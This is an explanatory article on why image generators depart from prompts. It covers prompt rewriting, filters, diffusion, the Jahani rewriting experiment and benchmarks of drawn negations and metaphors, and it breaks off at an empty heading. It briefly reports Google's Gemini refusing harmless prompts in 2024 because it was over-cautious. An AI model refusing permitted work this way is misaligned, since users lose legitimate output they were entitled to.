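# Why image generators return unexpected pictures when their default settings are loosened

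## How a prompt becomes an image, and what a default is

An image generator is a computer program that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Many generators also accept images as part of the prompt. The most widely used ones are now built into chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the November announcement of the company's current image model. No prompt describes everything a picture has to show, so the generator fills in the rest, and its makers set defaults for how it does so. When someone loosens those defaults, the picture may include things that weren't requested or leave out things that were.

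In April 2026, for example, a Twitter user named Scott asked ChatGPT Images 2.0, then OpenAI's newest image model, for a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. He wanted the scene to look "very chaotic", with all of them just managing to balance. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) posted the result on his blog. The picture showed the whole stack, along with a police car chasing the bicycle down a dirt track, a slice of pizza, a can and a cowboy hat falling through the air, and a road sign in the background that read "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". Willison checked the prompt and confirmed that Scott had not asked for the sign.

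The police car and the falling pizza are at least plausible readings of "very chaotic", since something has to make the scene chaotic. The sign and its wording, however, are a clear case of unrequested content, meaning something visible in the picture that the prompt neither asked for nor implied.

Scott's 37-word prompt did not specify the weather, the time of day, the colour of the bicycle or anything in the background, but a finished picture cannot leave any of these blank. A prompt that leaves out details the picture must show is called underspecified. In practice, every prompt is underspecified to some degree. *Draw and Tell* (2026), a paper on image models that also describe what they draw, tested an extreme case with 100 prompts of one or two words each. A picture of a single object still needs a setting, a style and a composition, and an abstract word or a number must be interpreted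 before anything can be drawn.

Longer prompts narrow the gap without closing it. The test prompt in The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates* also has a horse riding an astronaut. It specifies, partly in capitals, that the horse must be the rider, but not where the scene takes place. *FiRe* (2026), a paper on checking and refining generated images, used ratings of how concrete individual words are to sort the 1,065 prompts of an established benchmark, and classed 554 as containing expressions that are hard to verify from a picture. The measure catches only vague words, and a prompt made entirely of concrete words can still omit the lighting, so 554 is better read as a minimum for the number of prompts that leave something open.

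### From the user's text to the picture shown

In a chatbot, the user's text usually goes first to a language model, which writes the prompt the image generator receives. *AtelierEval* (2026), a benchmark of skill at writing image prompts, describes this arrangement in ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao. In xAI's system, the chat model determines when to make a picture, writes the image prompt and picks the image's proportions, according to *Image generation*, a page of xAI's developer documentation. Developers who already have the exact prompt can call the generator directly.

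This step, called prompt rewriting, can change the request even when the new text looks much like the old. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*, the original prompt asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter, although the original wording would also allow the cat to wear it. It also adds that both animals are cute and friendly and that the style is heartwarming. Some developers try to limit such additions. The rewriter's instructions in *Lens* (2026), a paper presenting an image model, permit "reasonable visual details" but forbid "new important objects". A road sign with a joke on it would probably break that rule, though it is debatable whether the sign counts as "important".

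Content filters come next. They check the prompt or the finished picture and can block either. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes their order. A system card is a provider's published account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards. Language models first check the request and refuse it if it violates policy. A separate monitoring model then checks all text and images before they enter the image generator. The same monitor checks the finished picture before the user sees it. If the picture fails this check, it has already been generated but is not shown to the user.

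Because of this sequence, the statement that "the model" added the road sign could mean two things. A chat model may have written the sign into a revised prompt, or the generator may have added it when the prompt didn't mention one. Developers who use OpenAI's chat models to make pictures can check which happened, because the system returns the revised prompt with the image. Willison checked Scott's own words, which rules out Scott as the source of the sign but leaves both other possibilities open.

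### How the generator works

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers take a real picture, mix random noise into it and have a neural network predict the noise. The noisy picture at step *t* is

z_t = α_t z_0 + σ_t ε

where z_0 is the clean picture (in most current systems, a compressed encoding of it), ε is random noise, and α_t and σ_t set the proportions of the mixture. The network receives z_t, the step number and an encoding of the prompt, and its output is an estimate of ε. Making a new picture reverses the process. The program starts from pure noise, uses the network's estimate to remove some of it, and repeats this over a few dozen steps until a picture remains. Because each estimate depends on the prompt, the noise resolves into something that fits the prompt, and a setting called guidance controls how strongly each step is pushed that way.

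The details that the prompt left open take shape during the same steps. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) studied when this happens in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available generator. They trained a language model to read the generator's internal activity partway through a run and answer questions about the final picture. In one example, the prompt "capital letter a" produced a dark green letter, although it names no colour. The researchers tested 3,000 questions about such unstated details at steps 6, 13 and 21 of a 28-step run. Accuracy on layout, lighting and viewpoint rose little after step 6, which suggests that these are largely settled early. Accuracy on colours, textures, clothing and hair rose much more. A wrong answer at step 6 does not prove that the colour was still open, since the language model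 may have failed to find information that was there. But the experiment makes it fairly clear that a diffusion model has no separate stage for adding details the prompt left open, and that the letter and its green colour form from the same noise.

A generator built into a chatbot can work differently. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasts the company's new image generation, "embedded natively" in the chat model GPT-4o, with its older DALL·E series. A chat model produces text as a sequence of tokens, which are small units such as fragments of words. It picks each token at random, with probabilities that depend on all the earlier tokens. A built-in generator can make pictures in much the same way, with tokens that stand for pieces of an image. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, the company's GPT Image models before GPT-Image-2 used 272 such tokens for a square picture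 at low quality and 4,160 at high quality. Whatever the network has learned from text, including jokes and captions, can therefore directly influence the picture. This might explain a sign whose wording suits the scene so well, but it is only a guess, because OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) does not describe the generator's architecture.

Both designs involve chance. In a diffusion model, chance comes from the starting noise, which is fixed by a number called the seed. The program can reproduce a picture from the same model, settings, prompt and seed, but changing the seed gives a different picture. Researchers use seeds to control for chance when comparing models. *Draw and Tell*, for example, ran every prompt with seeds 0, 1 and 2 on every model. Users of commercial systems often lack this control. The table of settings in OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* includes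 no seed, and OpenAI advises developers to repeat each request and compare how often the result is acceptable. Scott's picture is a single result, so it cannot show whether the same prompt would produce a sign one time in two or one time in a thousand.

### Defaults, modes and what they control

A default is what the system does when neither the prompt nor a setting specifies something else. Some defaults are explicit choices by the provider. For instance, GPT-Image-2.6 has a `complexity` setting that controls how much the model plans before it renders the picture, and its value is "high" if the developer omits it. Other defaults, such as dark green for the letter a, are tendencies the model picked up in training without an engineer having to choose them.

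A default is not always the cautious option. OpenAI warns that higher complexity can "introduce unwanted changes", yet high is the default. The company illustrates the setting with a prompt for a paper-cut picture of a football team celebrating a championship in a packed stadium. The prompt mentions no lettering, but the word "CHAMPIONS" appears at all three levels, which suggests that it comes from the model's training more than from the setting. The word is on a large banner in front of the team at low and medium complexity, and on a sign in the stands at high complexity. There is only one picture per level, so some of that difference may be luck.

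A mode is a setting that changes several defaults at once. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has an instant mode and a thinking mode. The thinking mode adds reasoning, web search and the option to make several images from one prompt. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* says that the model researches the prompt and plans the composition before it starts generating the image. Willison did not record which mode Scott used. A preset is a mode that users see as a named button, such as "Fun" in xAI's Grok Imagine.

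The defaults that people loosen control the look of the picture, the interpretation of the prompt, or the content allowed. The look covers style, colour, lighting and composition. Someone who asks for a lighthouse and turns up a setting for artistic style may get a purple sky and a tilted horizon, but the picture still shows a lighthouse. Interpretation covers what the words are taken to mean. If a developer bypasses the chat model, the generator receives the phrase about the otter and the scarf as written and may put the scarf on the cat. Filters determine the content allowed. OpenAI's developer interface has a standard moderation level and a less restrictive one, and a bloody battle scene blocked at the first might pass at the second.

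These defaults can change independently, so a picture can look wild without containing anything objectionable, and an ordinary-looking one can contain something the standard filter would have stopped. Wording can also loosen a default without a change to the settings, as when Scott changed the interpretation with the words "very chaotic". The cases that follow are sorted by which default was loosened, because the same surprise can have several different causes.

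### How a picture can depart from a request

*AtelierEval* distinguishes a user's intent, which may be a vague idea or a mental image, from the literal intent of the prompt, meaning what its text states and implies. A picture can satisfy one and miss the other. Measured against the text, departures take several forms:

- Addition. The road sign is one example. In September Willison (2026) asked GPT-Image-2.5 to add a raccoon scientist to a chart about the use of coding agents. The raccoon came with a desk, a mug bearing OpenAI's logo and three books, one of them titled "AI AGENTS".
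- Omission. Willison (2026), in *Where’s the raccoon with the ham radio?*, described a hunt for a raccoon that a prompt had requested in a puzzle picture. When someone had a model circle the animal, the circle came back around a raccoon that was not in the original picture at all.
- Substitution. Will Keleher, in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, asked for a spider without its left front leg and got one without a different leg. Substitution can also be deliberate. OpenAI trained thinking mode to make a safe transformation of some disallowed requests, which means answering with an altered, permitted picture instead of a refusal. OpenAI calls the technique behind this "Safe Completions".
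- Literal reading. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) includes a prompt whose content the generator had to infer. The generator drew the sentence itself, as lettering.
- Refusal. The user gets no picture. OpenAI's developer guide uses the example of a poster humiliating a coworker, where the error message can give the category "harassment" and the stage at which the block occurred.

A departure is not necessarily a fault. The road sign arguably made Scott's picture funnier, and OpenAI recommends high complexity for prompts that leave design decisions open, to give the model more room. In the same guide, OpenAI tells users who want a sketch turned into a photograph to write "Do not add new elements or text". For business slides, it warns them to check any extra percentage the model has added. Unlike an invented joke on a road sign, an invented figure on a slide for investors could mislead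 someone.

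## DALL·E 3: a language model rewrites the prompt

OpenAI released DALL·E 3 in October 2023 as the image generator inside ChatGPT, which then ran on the language model GPT-4. Its predecessor, DALL·E 2, had worked directly from the user's words. With DALL·E 3, the user wrote to GPT-4, and GPT-4 wrote the prompt that the generator received. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company tuned GPT-4 to answer vague requests by "filling in interesting details to generate a more compelling image". According to the card, GPT-4 also removed the names of public figures, described branded objects in generic terms and gave people specific attributes.

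A member of the DALL·E 3 team explained the technical reason for rewriting prompts on OpenAI's developer forum, in a thread titled *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*. OpenAI had trained the model on very detailed prompts, even for simple pictures, so it performed best with detailed prompts. Few people write such prompts, so GPT-4 rewrote what they submitted to be more like the text the model was trained on.

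### From six words to eighty-six

ChatGPT checked both requests and finished pictures for breaches of OpenAI's rules, as it still does. Between these checks, GPT-4 wrote a longer prompt, and DALL·E 3 made a picture from that text alone.

OpenAI also rewrote the prompts of developers who used DALL·E 3 through its programming interface (API) instead of the chat. The API returned the picture along with a field named `revised_prompt`, which contained the text that the generator had used. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a guide for customers who rented the model through the Azure cloud service, gives an example in which the six-word prompt "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" is expanded to 86 words. The table sorts the contents of the revised prompt by where they came from.

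| Detail in the revised prompt | Origin |
|---|---|
| Watercolour painting, Seattle skyline | Requested |
| High-rise buildings | Implied by "skyline" |
| The Space Needle, standing prominently | The tower is arguably implied, its prominence is added |
| A "soft and vivid" manner of painting | Added |
| A setting sun and warm colours | Added |
| Green parks | Added |
| The winding blue water of Puget Sound | Added |
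| Mount Rainier in the distance, covered in snow | Added |
| A play of light and shadow, for "depth and dynamism" | Added |

If GPT-4 had not written "setting sun", DALL·E 3 would still have had to produce some kind of lighting. Mount Rainier was an optional addition, since a painting of Seattle can leave it out. None of GPT-4's additions contradict the request, but they would have surprised a user who had imagined the city under grey drizzle.

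A developer could tell from the field that GPT-4 had added the mountain to the prompt. A ferry in the painting would have come from the image generator, since neither prompt mentions one.

Sending the same prompt twice could give quite different pictures, because both GPT-4's wording and DALL·E 3's starting noise changed each time. One developer in the forum thread found an instruction that made GPT-4 pass the prompt on unchanged, but still got a different picture on every attempt. Others asked OpenAI for a seed, a number that would let them reuse the same starting noise.

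The developer who started the thread had asked for an "acrylic painting of a sunflower with bees", and GPT-4 added pollen on the bees, mottled seeds and a blue sky with wispy clouds. The developer called the picture beautiful "but too much" and tried again with the sentence "Do not revise my prompt", which had no effect. The member of the DALL·E 3 team then suggested two workarounds. The first, claiming to be testing the tool with extremely simple prompts, worked. The second was to state that the prompt already had full detail, but GPT-4 still wrote a long description, in which the leaves stood around the flower like "knights guarding a castle", a comparison that a generator might draw literally. The team member replied that the second method only worked for prompts that really were long and detailed.

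These tricks were necessary because DALL·E 3 had no switch for turning rewriting off. Developers could, however, set the style to "vivid", the default, or "natural". OpenAI's API reference described vivid images as leaning towards the hyper-real and dramatic, and natural ones as less hyper-real. A developer who changed no settings therefore got both a longer prompt and a more dramatic look. It is unclear whether the style setting acted on the rewritten prompt, the generator or both. Microsoft's request for the Seattle painting set no style, and the revised prompt contained the word "vivid", but that could easily be a coincidence.

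### Sexualised pictures and the people drawn by default

While preparing the model for release, OpenAI found that early versions sometimes returned suggestive pictures for innocent prompts. One prompt described a person enjoying a picnic in a park, with snacks on a checkered blanket. Another described a woman named Sarah with her mouth wide open and her arms folded near her chest, as if shocked. The problem affected both men and women but was most noticeable with women. OpenAI attributed it to image generators' tendency to sexualise people by default.

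OpenAI measured the problem with a set of harmless prompts that were likely to trigger it. Real examples were hard to find, so the company had GPT-4 write more. The launch version produced suggestive pictures for 0.7 percent of the set. The system card gives neither the number of prompts nor the rate for the earlier version, so the size of the improvement is unknown. A classifier appears to have counted the suggestive pictures, in which case the figure excludes any it missed. The rate in everyday use was presumably lower, because OpenAI chose the prompts to provoke the fault.

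To address these pictures, OpenAI described a technique called classifier guidance. When a classifier flagged a finished picture as racy, the system sent the prompt to DALL·E 3 a second time. During this second run, the classifier steered the removal of noise away from pictures that it would flag. This changed how the generator filled in details that the prompt left open, without rewriting the prompt.

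It could help only if the classifier detected the problem. OpenAI tested this on 64 difficult images, many of which were harmless except for a small area. The first version of the classifier caught one of them. OpenAI then cleaned up the training data, added harmless pictures with a patch of a racy one pasted in, and ran the classifier on three overlapping crops of each picture. The final version caught 50 of the 64. On another test set, the share of harmless pictures it wrongly flagged fell from 22 percent to about 10 percent.

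Rewriting played a larger part in keeping public figures out of pictures. GPT-4 changed "Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii", for example, to "A political leader on a beach in Hawaii". The early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew a public figure even after GPT-4 had removed the name. OpenAI added refusals, a longer list of blocked names and a classifier for finished pictures. In a test with 500 prompts that asked for public figures, the share of pictures showing one fell from 2.5 percent to zero.

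Rewriting was also OpenAI's main tool for changing who appeared in pictures when the prompt did not specify. In a trial before launch, the people DALL·E 3 drew were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI then changed GPT-4's instructions so that a request like "A portrait of a veterinarian" would lead to prompts describing a wider range of people. The generator's own tendencies stayed the same, but they affected fewer details because the rewritten prompts specified more.

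OpenAI compared several versions of this fix. It scored the prompts, not the pictures, on whether GPT-4 added gender and race where needed and how varied the additions were. OpenAI cautions that the scores are meaningful only relative to each other. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the revised ones 64.0. Adding a second round of rewriting raised the score to 75.3 with GPT-4, or to 77.1 with a smaller model trained for the task. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version, the lowest-scoring fix, because a second round would have made the system slower and more complex.

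The fix also introduced errors, which OpenAI calls over-grounding. The rewritten version of a prompt about tiny potato kings ruling a kingdom of potato farms placed two humans among the potato citizens, a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles. Even adding one word could change more than intended. Adding "Japanese" to a prompt about an elderly gentleman reading a newspaper in a park changed both the man and the blurred scenery behind him. In a prompt for a concert scene, describing the guitarist as Asian made the violinist beside him look Asian too, although the prompt did not specify her ethnicity.

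### Google's Gemini in February 2024

Google ran into a much more public version of this problem a few months later. At the start of February 2024, it added an image generator, built on the Imagen 2 model, to its chatbot Gemini. Users soon found that requests for historical scenes could produce people who did not fit the period. Gizmodo (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, as well as apparent refusals to draw white people. Google halted the feature on 22 February (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

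The next day, Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained what had happened in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. The first fault would explain the soldiers, and the second would explain the refusals. A correction that checks only whether a prompt names an ethnicity will treat "football players" and "German soldiers in 1943" alike, although the first leaves ethnicity open and the second mostly does not.

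Raghavan used the word "tuning" and did not say whether a language model had rewritten users' prompts, so the episode is better evidence about corrections that ignore context than about rewriting. Google promised to test the feature extensively before turning it back on. In August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that pictures of people would return with a new model, Imagen 3, initially for paying users and in English. The company had improved its test sets and had people try to provoke failures. It also excluded photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals and all depictions of minors.

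### An experiment on what rewriting costs the user

The developers on OpenAI's forum had complained that rewriting made it harder to get the picture they wanted. Jahani, Manning and colleagues tested this in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024). In December 2023 they recruited 2,059 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person saw one of 15 target images, drawn from business and marketing, graphic design and architectural photography, and had up to 25 minutes to reproduce it using at least 10 prompts. Participants earned $4, plus $8 if their best picture was among the top fifth. The analysis covers the 1,893 people who wrote enough prompts, did not keep repeating the same one and completed a final survey.

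The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three systems:

- DALL·E 2, which did not rewrite prompts.
- DALL·E 3 with its usual rewriting by GPT-4.
- DALL·E 3 with a hidden instruction that told GPT-4 to leave the prompt unchanged. The researchers called this version "verbatim".

Participants did not know which system they had, or that anything might alter their prompts.

To score the results, the researchers used CLIP, a neural network that converts a picture into a list of numbers in such a way that similar pictures get similar lists. Because the same prompt gives a different picture each time, they generated ten pictures per prompt and averaged:

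score = (1/10) Σ cos(e(x_i), e(t))

Here t is the target, x_i is the i-th of the ten pictures, and e is CLIP's encoding. The cosine is higher when two encodings point in more similar directions.

On average, people whose prompts went to DALL·E 3 unchanged scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL·E 2. When GPT-4 rewrote the prompts, as it usually does, the advantage was 0.0069. Rewriting therefore removed about 58 percent of the newer model's benefit, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 40 to 76 percent. The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning.

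In a second analysis, Jahani and colleagues took prompts written for DALL·E 2 and ran them on DALL·E 3 with rewriting off. Scores rose by 0.0084, about half of the total advantage. The other half came from the participants, who wrote prompts that were 24 percent longer with DALL·E 3 and more often refined what they had already written. With rewriting on, participants who could adapt their prompts to DALL·E 3 gained 0.0069, slightly less than the gain from running the old prompts without rewriting. That difference is too small to support much of a conclusion, but rewriting plausibly hinders trial and error, because a person who changes one word learns little about its effect if GPT-4 then rewrites the whole prompt.

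Rewriting removed 58 percent of a fairly small gain, since the full advantage of verbatim DALL·E 3 was only 0.19 standard deviations. Some prompts in the verbatim group were also rewritten, because GPT-4 sometimes did not follow the hidden instruction. CLIP is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, but the findings held up with DreamSim, a second measure designed to match how people perceive similarity.

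The experiment's most important limitation is that participants were copying a particular picture, so almost any invented detail took them further from it. Someone who just wants a nice watercolour of Seattle may like the mountain. The experiment is good evidence that DALL·E 3's rewriting hindered people who knew exactly what they wanted, but it did not test whether rewriting helped people without a specific picture in mind.

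### Rewriters in 2026

DALL·E 3 is no longer available. OpenAI notified developers of the shutdown on 14 November 2025, in a message quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI is making a huge mistake by deprecating DALL-E-3*. Microsoft retired the model from Azure on 4 March 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* listed 12 May as the shutdown date for its API. OpenAI removed the last version from ChatGPT at the end of August, according to Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images*.

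Prompt rewriting outlasted DALL·E 3, and *Lens*, a Microsoft paper from May 2026, describes it as standard in modern image generators. The reason is much the same as in 2023. Microsoft trained its model on 800 million pictures with captions averaging 109 words, and users still type much shorter prompts. Unlike then, developers now publish instructions for the rewriter to respect the user's wording.

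The *Lens* rewriter, by default OpenAI's language model GPT-5.5, must not change any object, attribute, action, relationship or setting the user described. If the prompt is detailed enough, the rewriter should leave it alone or make minimal edits. It may also work out simple implications. For example, if a prompt asks for a blackboard showing the answer to 2+2, the rewritten prompt should say that the board reads "2+2=4".

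The examples that accompany these rules are much freer. "A woman standing on a street" becomes a young woman with long dark hair, alone on a quiet city street just after sunrise, in a beige trench coat over a white dress. These additions are consistent with the request, so they arguably obey the rules, but they make the woman young, which is one of the defaults OpenAI was trying to counteract in 2023. In *Lens*, an example in the rewriter's instructions encourages that default. An instruction not to change what the user said doesn't protect what the user had in mind but left out.

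*Boogu-Image-0.1* (July 2026), a paper on an openly available image system, takes the stricter position that a rewriter should be "a translator, not an enhancer". It criticises rewriters that expand every prompt, and argues that a rewriter should return a prompt essentially unchanged if it is clear and free of conflicts. The paper argues that rewriting on this principle "can only help and never hurt".

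The rewriter can't always tell which prompts are clear. "Acrylic painting of a sunflower with bees" was clear to the developer who wrote it, but a member of the DALL·E 3 team used it as an example of a very simple prompt. The text alone doesn't show whether the developer left out the sky on purpose. *Boogu-Image-0.1* illustrates the benefits of rewriting with the prompt "Newton's Laws of Motion Poster". The rewritten version specifies a navy chalkboard, three sections, a book, a shopping cart, a rocket and a footer with an attribution. These additions probably make a better poster, but they look more like enhancement than translation.

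Still, there is good evidence that rewriting helps generators follow prompts. In *PromptEnhancer*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained a rewriter for Tencent's image model HunyuanImage 2.1. The rewriter produced eight versions of each prompt, the generator made a picture from each, and a scoring model rated how well the pictures matched the original prompt. Training then favoured the kinds of rewrites that had scored well. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.1 percentage points across 24 categories, improving in 20, staying the same in two and falling by less than one point in the other two. Counting improved by 15 points, and impossible scenes, such as a girl hanging from a giant dandelion above the clouds, by 17.2. The scoring model was trained on the same 24 categories used in the test, so the gains may be smaller on other kinds of prompts.

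Papers on newer systems also report gains. On a benchmark with English prompts, adding a rewriter that reasons before it writes raised the overall score of the main *Boogu-Image-0.1* model from 51.00 to 53.73. Creativity rose the most, by nearly nine points, and agreement with the prompt rose by three. *Lens* improved from 0.843 to 0.930 on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Part of that increase probably comes from tailoring prompts to the test, because the *Lens* team gave the rewriter special instructions for GenEval that explained how the automatic scoring worked and asked for well-separated objects on plain backgrounds.

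The quality of the rewriter matters too. When the *Lens* team replaced GPT-5.5 with the smallest language model it tried, the GenEval score dropped to 0.820, and the score for rendering long passages of text also dropped. Both scores were lower than with no rewriting.

These results are compatible with the experiment by Jahani and colleagues because the two kinds of test count different errors. The benchmarks mostly check whether the things in the prompt appear in the picture, so a picture of Seattle with an unrequested mountain would lose little or nothing. In the experiment, the same mountain would have lowered the score unless the target had one. Rewriting can therefore make a generator better at including what the user mentioned while making it worse at leaving out what the user did not want.

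Whether rewriting helps depends on the user. Someone with only a theme in mind gets a more finished picture with little effort. Rewriting also lets a provider adjust a default, such as who appears in a portrait of a veterinarian, without retraining the generator. But someone with a definite picture in mind has to find and undo unwanted additions, which is much harder if the rewritten prompt is hidden. DALL·E 3's `revised_prompt` field showed developers the rewritten prompt, though it did not give them control over the rewriting.

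## Prompt wording: when a word that is only mentioned gets drawn

A rewriter can add an object the user never mentioned, such as Mount Rainier in a prompt about Seattle. Sometimes, though, the user's own prompt names the unwanted object, but only to rule it out, compare something to it or place it out of sight, and the generator draws it anyway. In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this over-realization, meaning that something the prompt mentions appears in the picture in a way the prompt did not call for. The title refers to Anton Chekhov's rule that a pistol on the wall in one act of a play should go off in the next.

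### Four ways to mention something without asking for it

The researchers started from mental-spaces theory, which comes from linguistics. It holds that a sentence can describe a scene and also open separate "spaces" for beliefs, memories and comparisons, whose contents are not part of the scene. They apply this idea to four situations:

- Negation. A prompt for a bathroom with sinks and mirrors specifies "no horse anywhere in the scene". OmniGen2, an openly available model, drew a horse.
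- Imagination. A woman at a train station imagines her dead friend arriving on the next train. The friend could appear in a thought bubble but should not be standing on the platform.
- Figures of speech. "His vest is as green as a cucumber" describes a colour. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large put a cucumber on the man's head.
- Things hidden from view. A closed Batman cookie jar contains gingerbread men. The same model showed the gingerbread men.

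The last situation can occur even when the prompt has no warning word such as "hidden" or "closed". One prompt has Tom behind a desk, reading a letter from his mother that says "I miss you". Gemini drew the page facing the camera, so the viewer can read the words but Tom is looking at the back.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the possible outcomes with the prompt "The coach is as fierce as a tiger." In one picture, the coach has a tiger's head. This is disruptive over-realization, because the picture no longer makes sense as the scene the prompt describes. In another, produced by Gemini, the coach is an ordinary man, but a tiger appears on the team's emblem and banner. This is silent over-realization, because the picture still makes sense but the tiger is there only because the prompt used the word.

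The other two pictures are correct. One is a poster with a tiger looming behind the coach, which viewers would take as a comment on his character. The other has no tiger and shows the coach's fierceness in his face and posture.

Silent over-realization is a debatable category, since many real teams have a tiger on their banner. The researchers treat it as a warning and report it separately from disruptive cases. It usually recurs with a different seed. When an open model produced a silent case, its second picture for the same prompt was also over-realized 90 percent of the time, and disruptive in a third of cases.

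### The OverReal test

The researchers' benchmark, OverReal, has 698 prompts. They built 200 negation prompts from templates and wrote the rest by hand: 75 about imagination, 237 with figures of speech and 186 about hidden things. They kept a handwritten prompt only if at least one of three trial pictures from Gemini showed the error and a second reviewer agreed, so most of the benchmark is made up of prompts on which Gemini had already failed.

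They ran the prompts on three proprietary systems (OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, Google's Nano Banana and Ideogram v3) and five open models (FLUX.1-dev, Qwen-Image, OmniGen2, and the medium and large versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5). The open models received the exact prompt, while the proprietary systems rewrote it first.

Two people independently labelled each of 2,841 pictures. There were far more pictures than people could label, so for the main results Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, answered a series of yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it contained a tiger at all. The researchers compared its verdicts with the human labels using Cohen's kappa:

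κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa for whether a picture was over-realized was 0.70 between the automatic judge and the human labels, and 0.75 between the two human labellers. The gap was wider for hidden things, at 0.60 against 0.79, so those results are less certain.

A tiger could also appear for reasons unrelated to the comparison, so as a control the researchers replaced the word with a blank and generated the pictures again. The object then appeared in at most 9 percent of pictures for any combination of system and situation, so coincidence explains little of the results below.

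### Results

The share of over-realized pictures, weighted by the number of prompts in each situation, ranged from 41 percent for Ideogram to 73 percent for Qwen-Image. The table gives the range within each group of systems. Its last column comes from a separate set of 397 everyday prompts.

| Situation | Three proprietary systems | Five open models | Everyday prompts, all eight systems |
|---|---|---|---|
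| Negation | 2–12% | 34–64% | 60% |
| Imagination | 53–61% | 73–89% | 51% |
| Figures of speech | 32–51% | 39–62% | 28% |
| Hidden things | 69–95% | 75–89% | 80% |

If we count only the disruptive cases, leaving out ones that some people would not mind, such as a tiger on a banner, the rates for figures of speech fall to between 7 and 28 percent. The rates for hidden things stay at 54 percent or more for every system.

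The highest rate was Nano Banana's 95 percent on prompts about hidden things. Gemini's failures determined which prompts entered the benchmark, and this may have put Nano Banana, also a Google model, at a disadvantage. On everyday prompts about hidden things, its rate was 77 percent, and five of the other systems did worse.

To find the everyday prompts, the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 from two collections of real users' prompts. Only 202, about 2 percent, fitted one of the four situations. Just three involved imagination and eight involved hidden things, so the researchers searched the rest of the collections for more. One researcher then relabelled 202 of the resulting pictures by hand and found that the automatic judge had been somewhat too strict. Correcting for this lowers the four rates to 51, 42, 26 and 68 percent, in the order of the table.

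Everyday prompts with negation were much harder than the templates. Even GPT-Image-1.5, which failed on 2 percent of the templates, failed on 28 percent of the everyday prompts. The templates mostly exclude an unrelated object, such as a horse in a bathroom, whereas users mostly asked for a subject without one of its parts, such as a face with no nose or shoes without laces.

Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NegT2IBench*, found a similar weakness in eleven open model configurations. The pictures were right 85.0 percent of the time for prompts that gave an object's colour, such as "a red cup", but only 31.3 percent of the time for prompts like "a non-red cup". Both kinds of prompt required the object to be present, so a model could not pass by leaving out the cup. Across the whole benchmark, 41.5 percent of the failed requirements failed because the picture showed exactly what the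 prompt had excluded.

### Newer models

OverReal does not cover OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and its successors, Google's Nano Banana Pro, xAI's Grok Imagine, Midjourney, FLUX.2 or Qwen-Image-2.1. It also leaves out Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Preview, which is cited in *Blending Concepts* (2026), a benchmark of visual metaphors. Other researchers have tested some of these models on one situation each.

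Image generators show little sign of progress on figures of speech. In *Presence Is Not Faithfulness*, Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) gave five models 193 figurative prompts in Chinese, English, Japanese and Arabic. When one Arabic prompt likened a sunset to wine, the picture had a glass of wine in the foreground. GPT-5.5 graded each picture from 0 to 3 on whether it avoided drawing the thing used for comparison. About 61 percent of GPT-Image-2's pictures received one of the two lowest grades, the same share as for DALL·E 2, which is several generations older. The share was 57 percent for Nano Banana Pro and 53 percent for Grok Imagine. These percentages are not directly comparable with OverReal's, which used a different grading scale.

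*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) tested how six models, including FLUX.2 and Midjourney v7, handle negation. Each negated prompt was paired with a positive version, such as an unlit lamp with a lit one. The score was how strongly the negated thing appeared under the positive prompt minus how strongly it appeared under the negated one, and a perfect score would be 1. GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the model behind Nano Banana, scored about 0.09, and the three open models, including FLUX.2, scored at most 0.038.

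These scores look much worse than OverReal's 2 percent failure rate for GPT-Image-1.5 on templates, partly because the prompts include harder wording, such as "unopened" and "hidden from view". The automatic detectors also averaged only about 0.64 even when the prompt asked for the thing, so a score of 0.09 does not mean that the model obeyed 9 percent of the time. The more informative result may be that the models almost never drew something only when told not to. They mostly drew similar pictures whether the prompt asked for it or ruled it out.

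### What happens inside the generator

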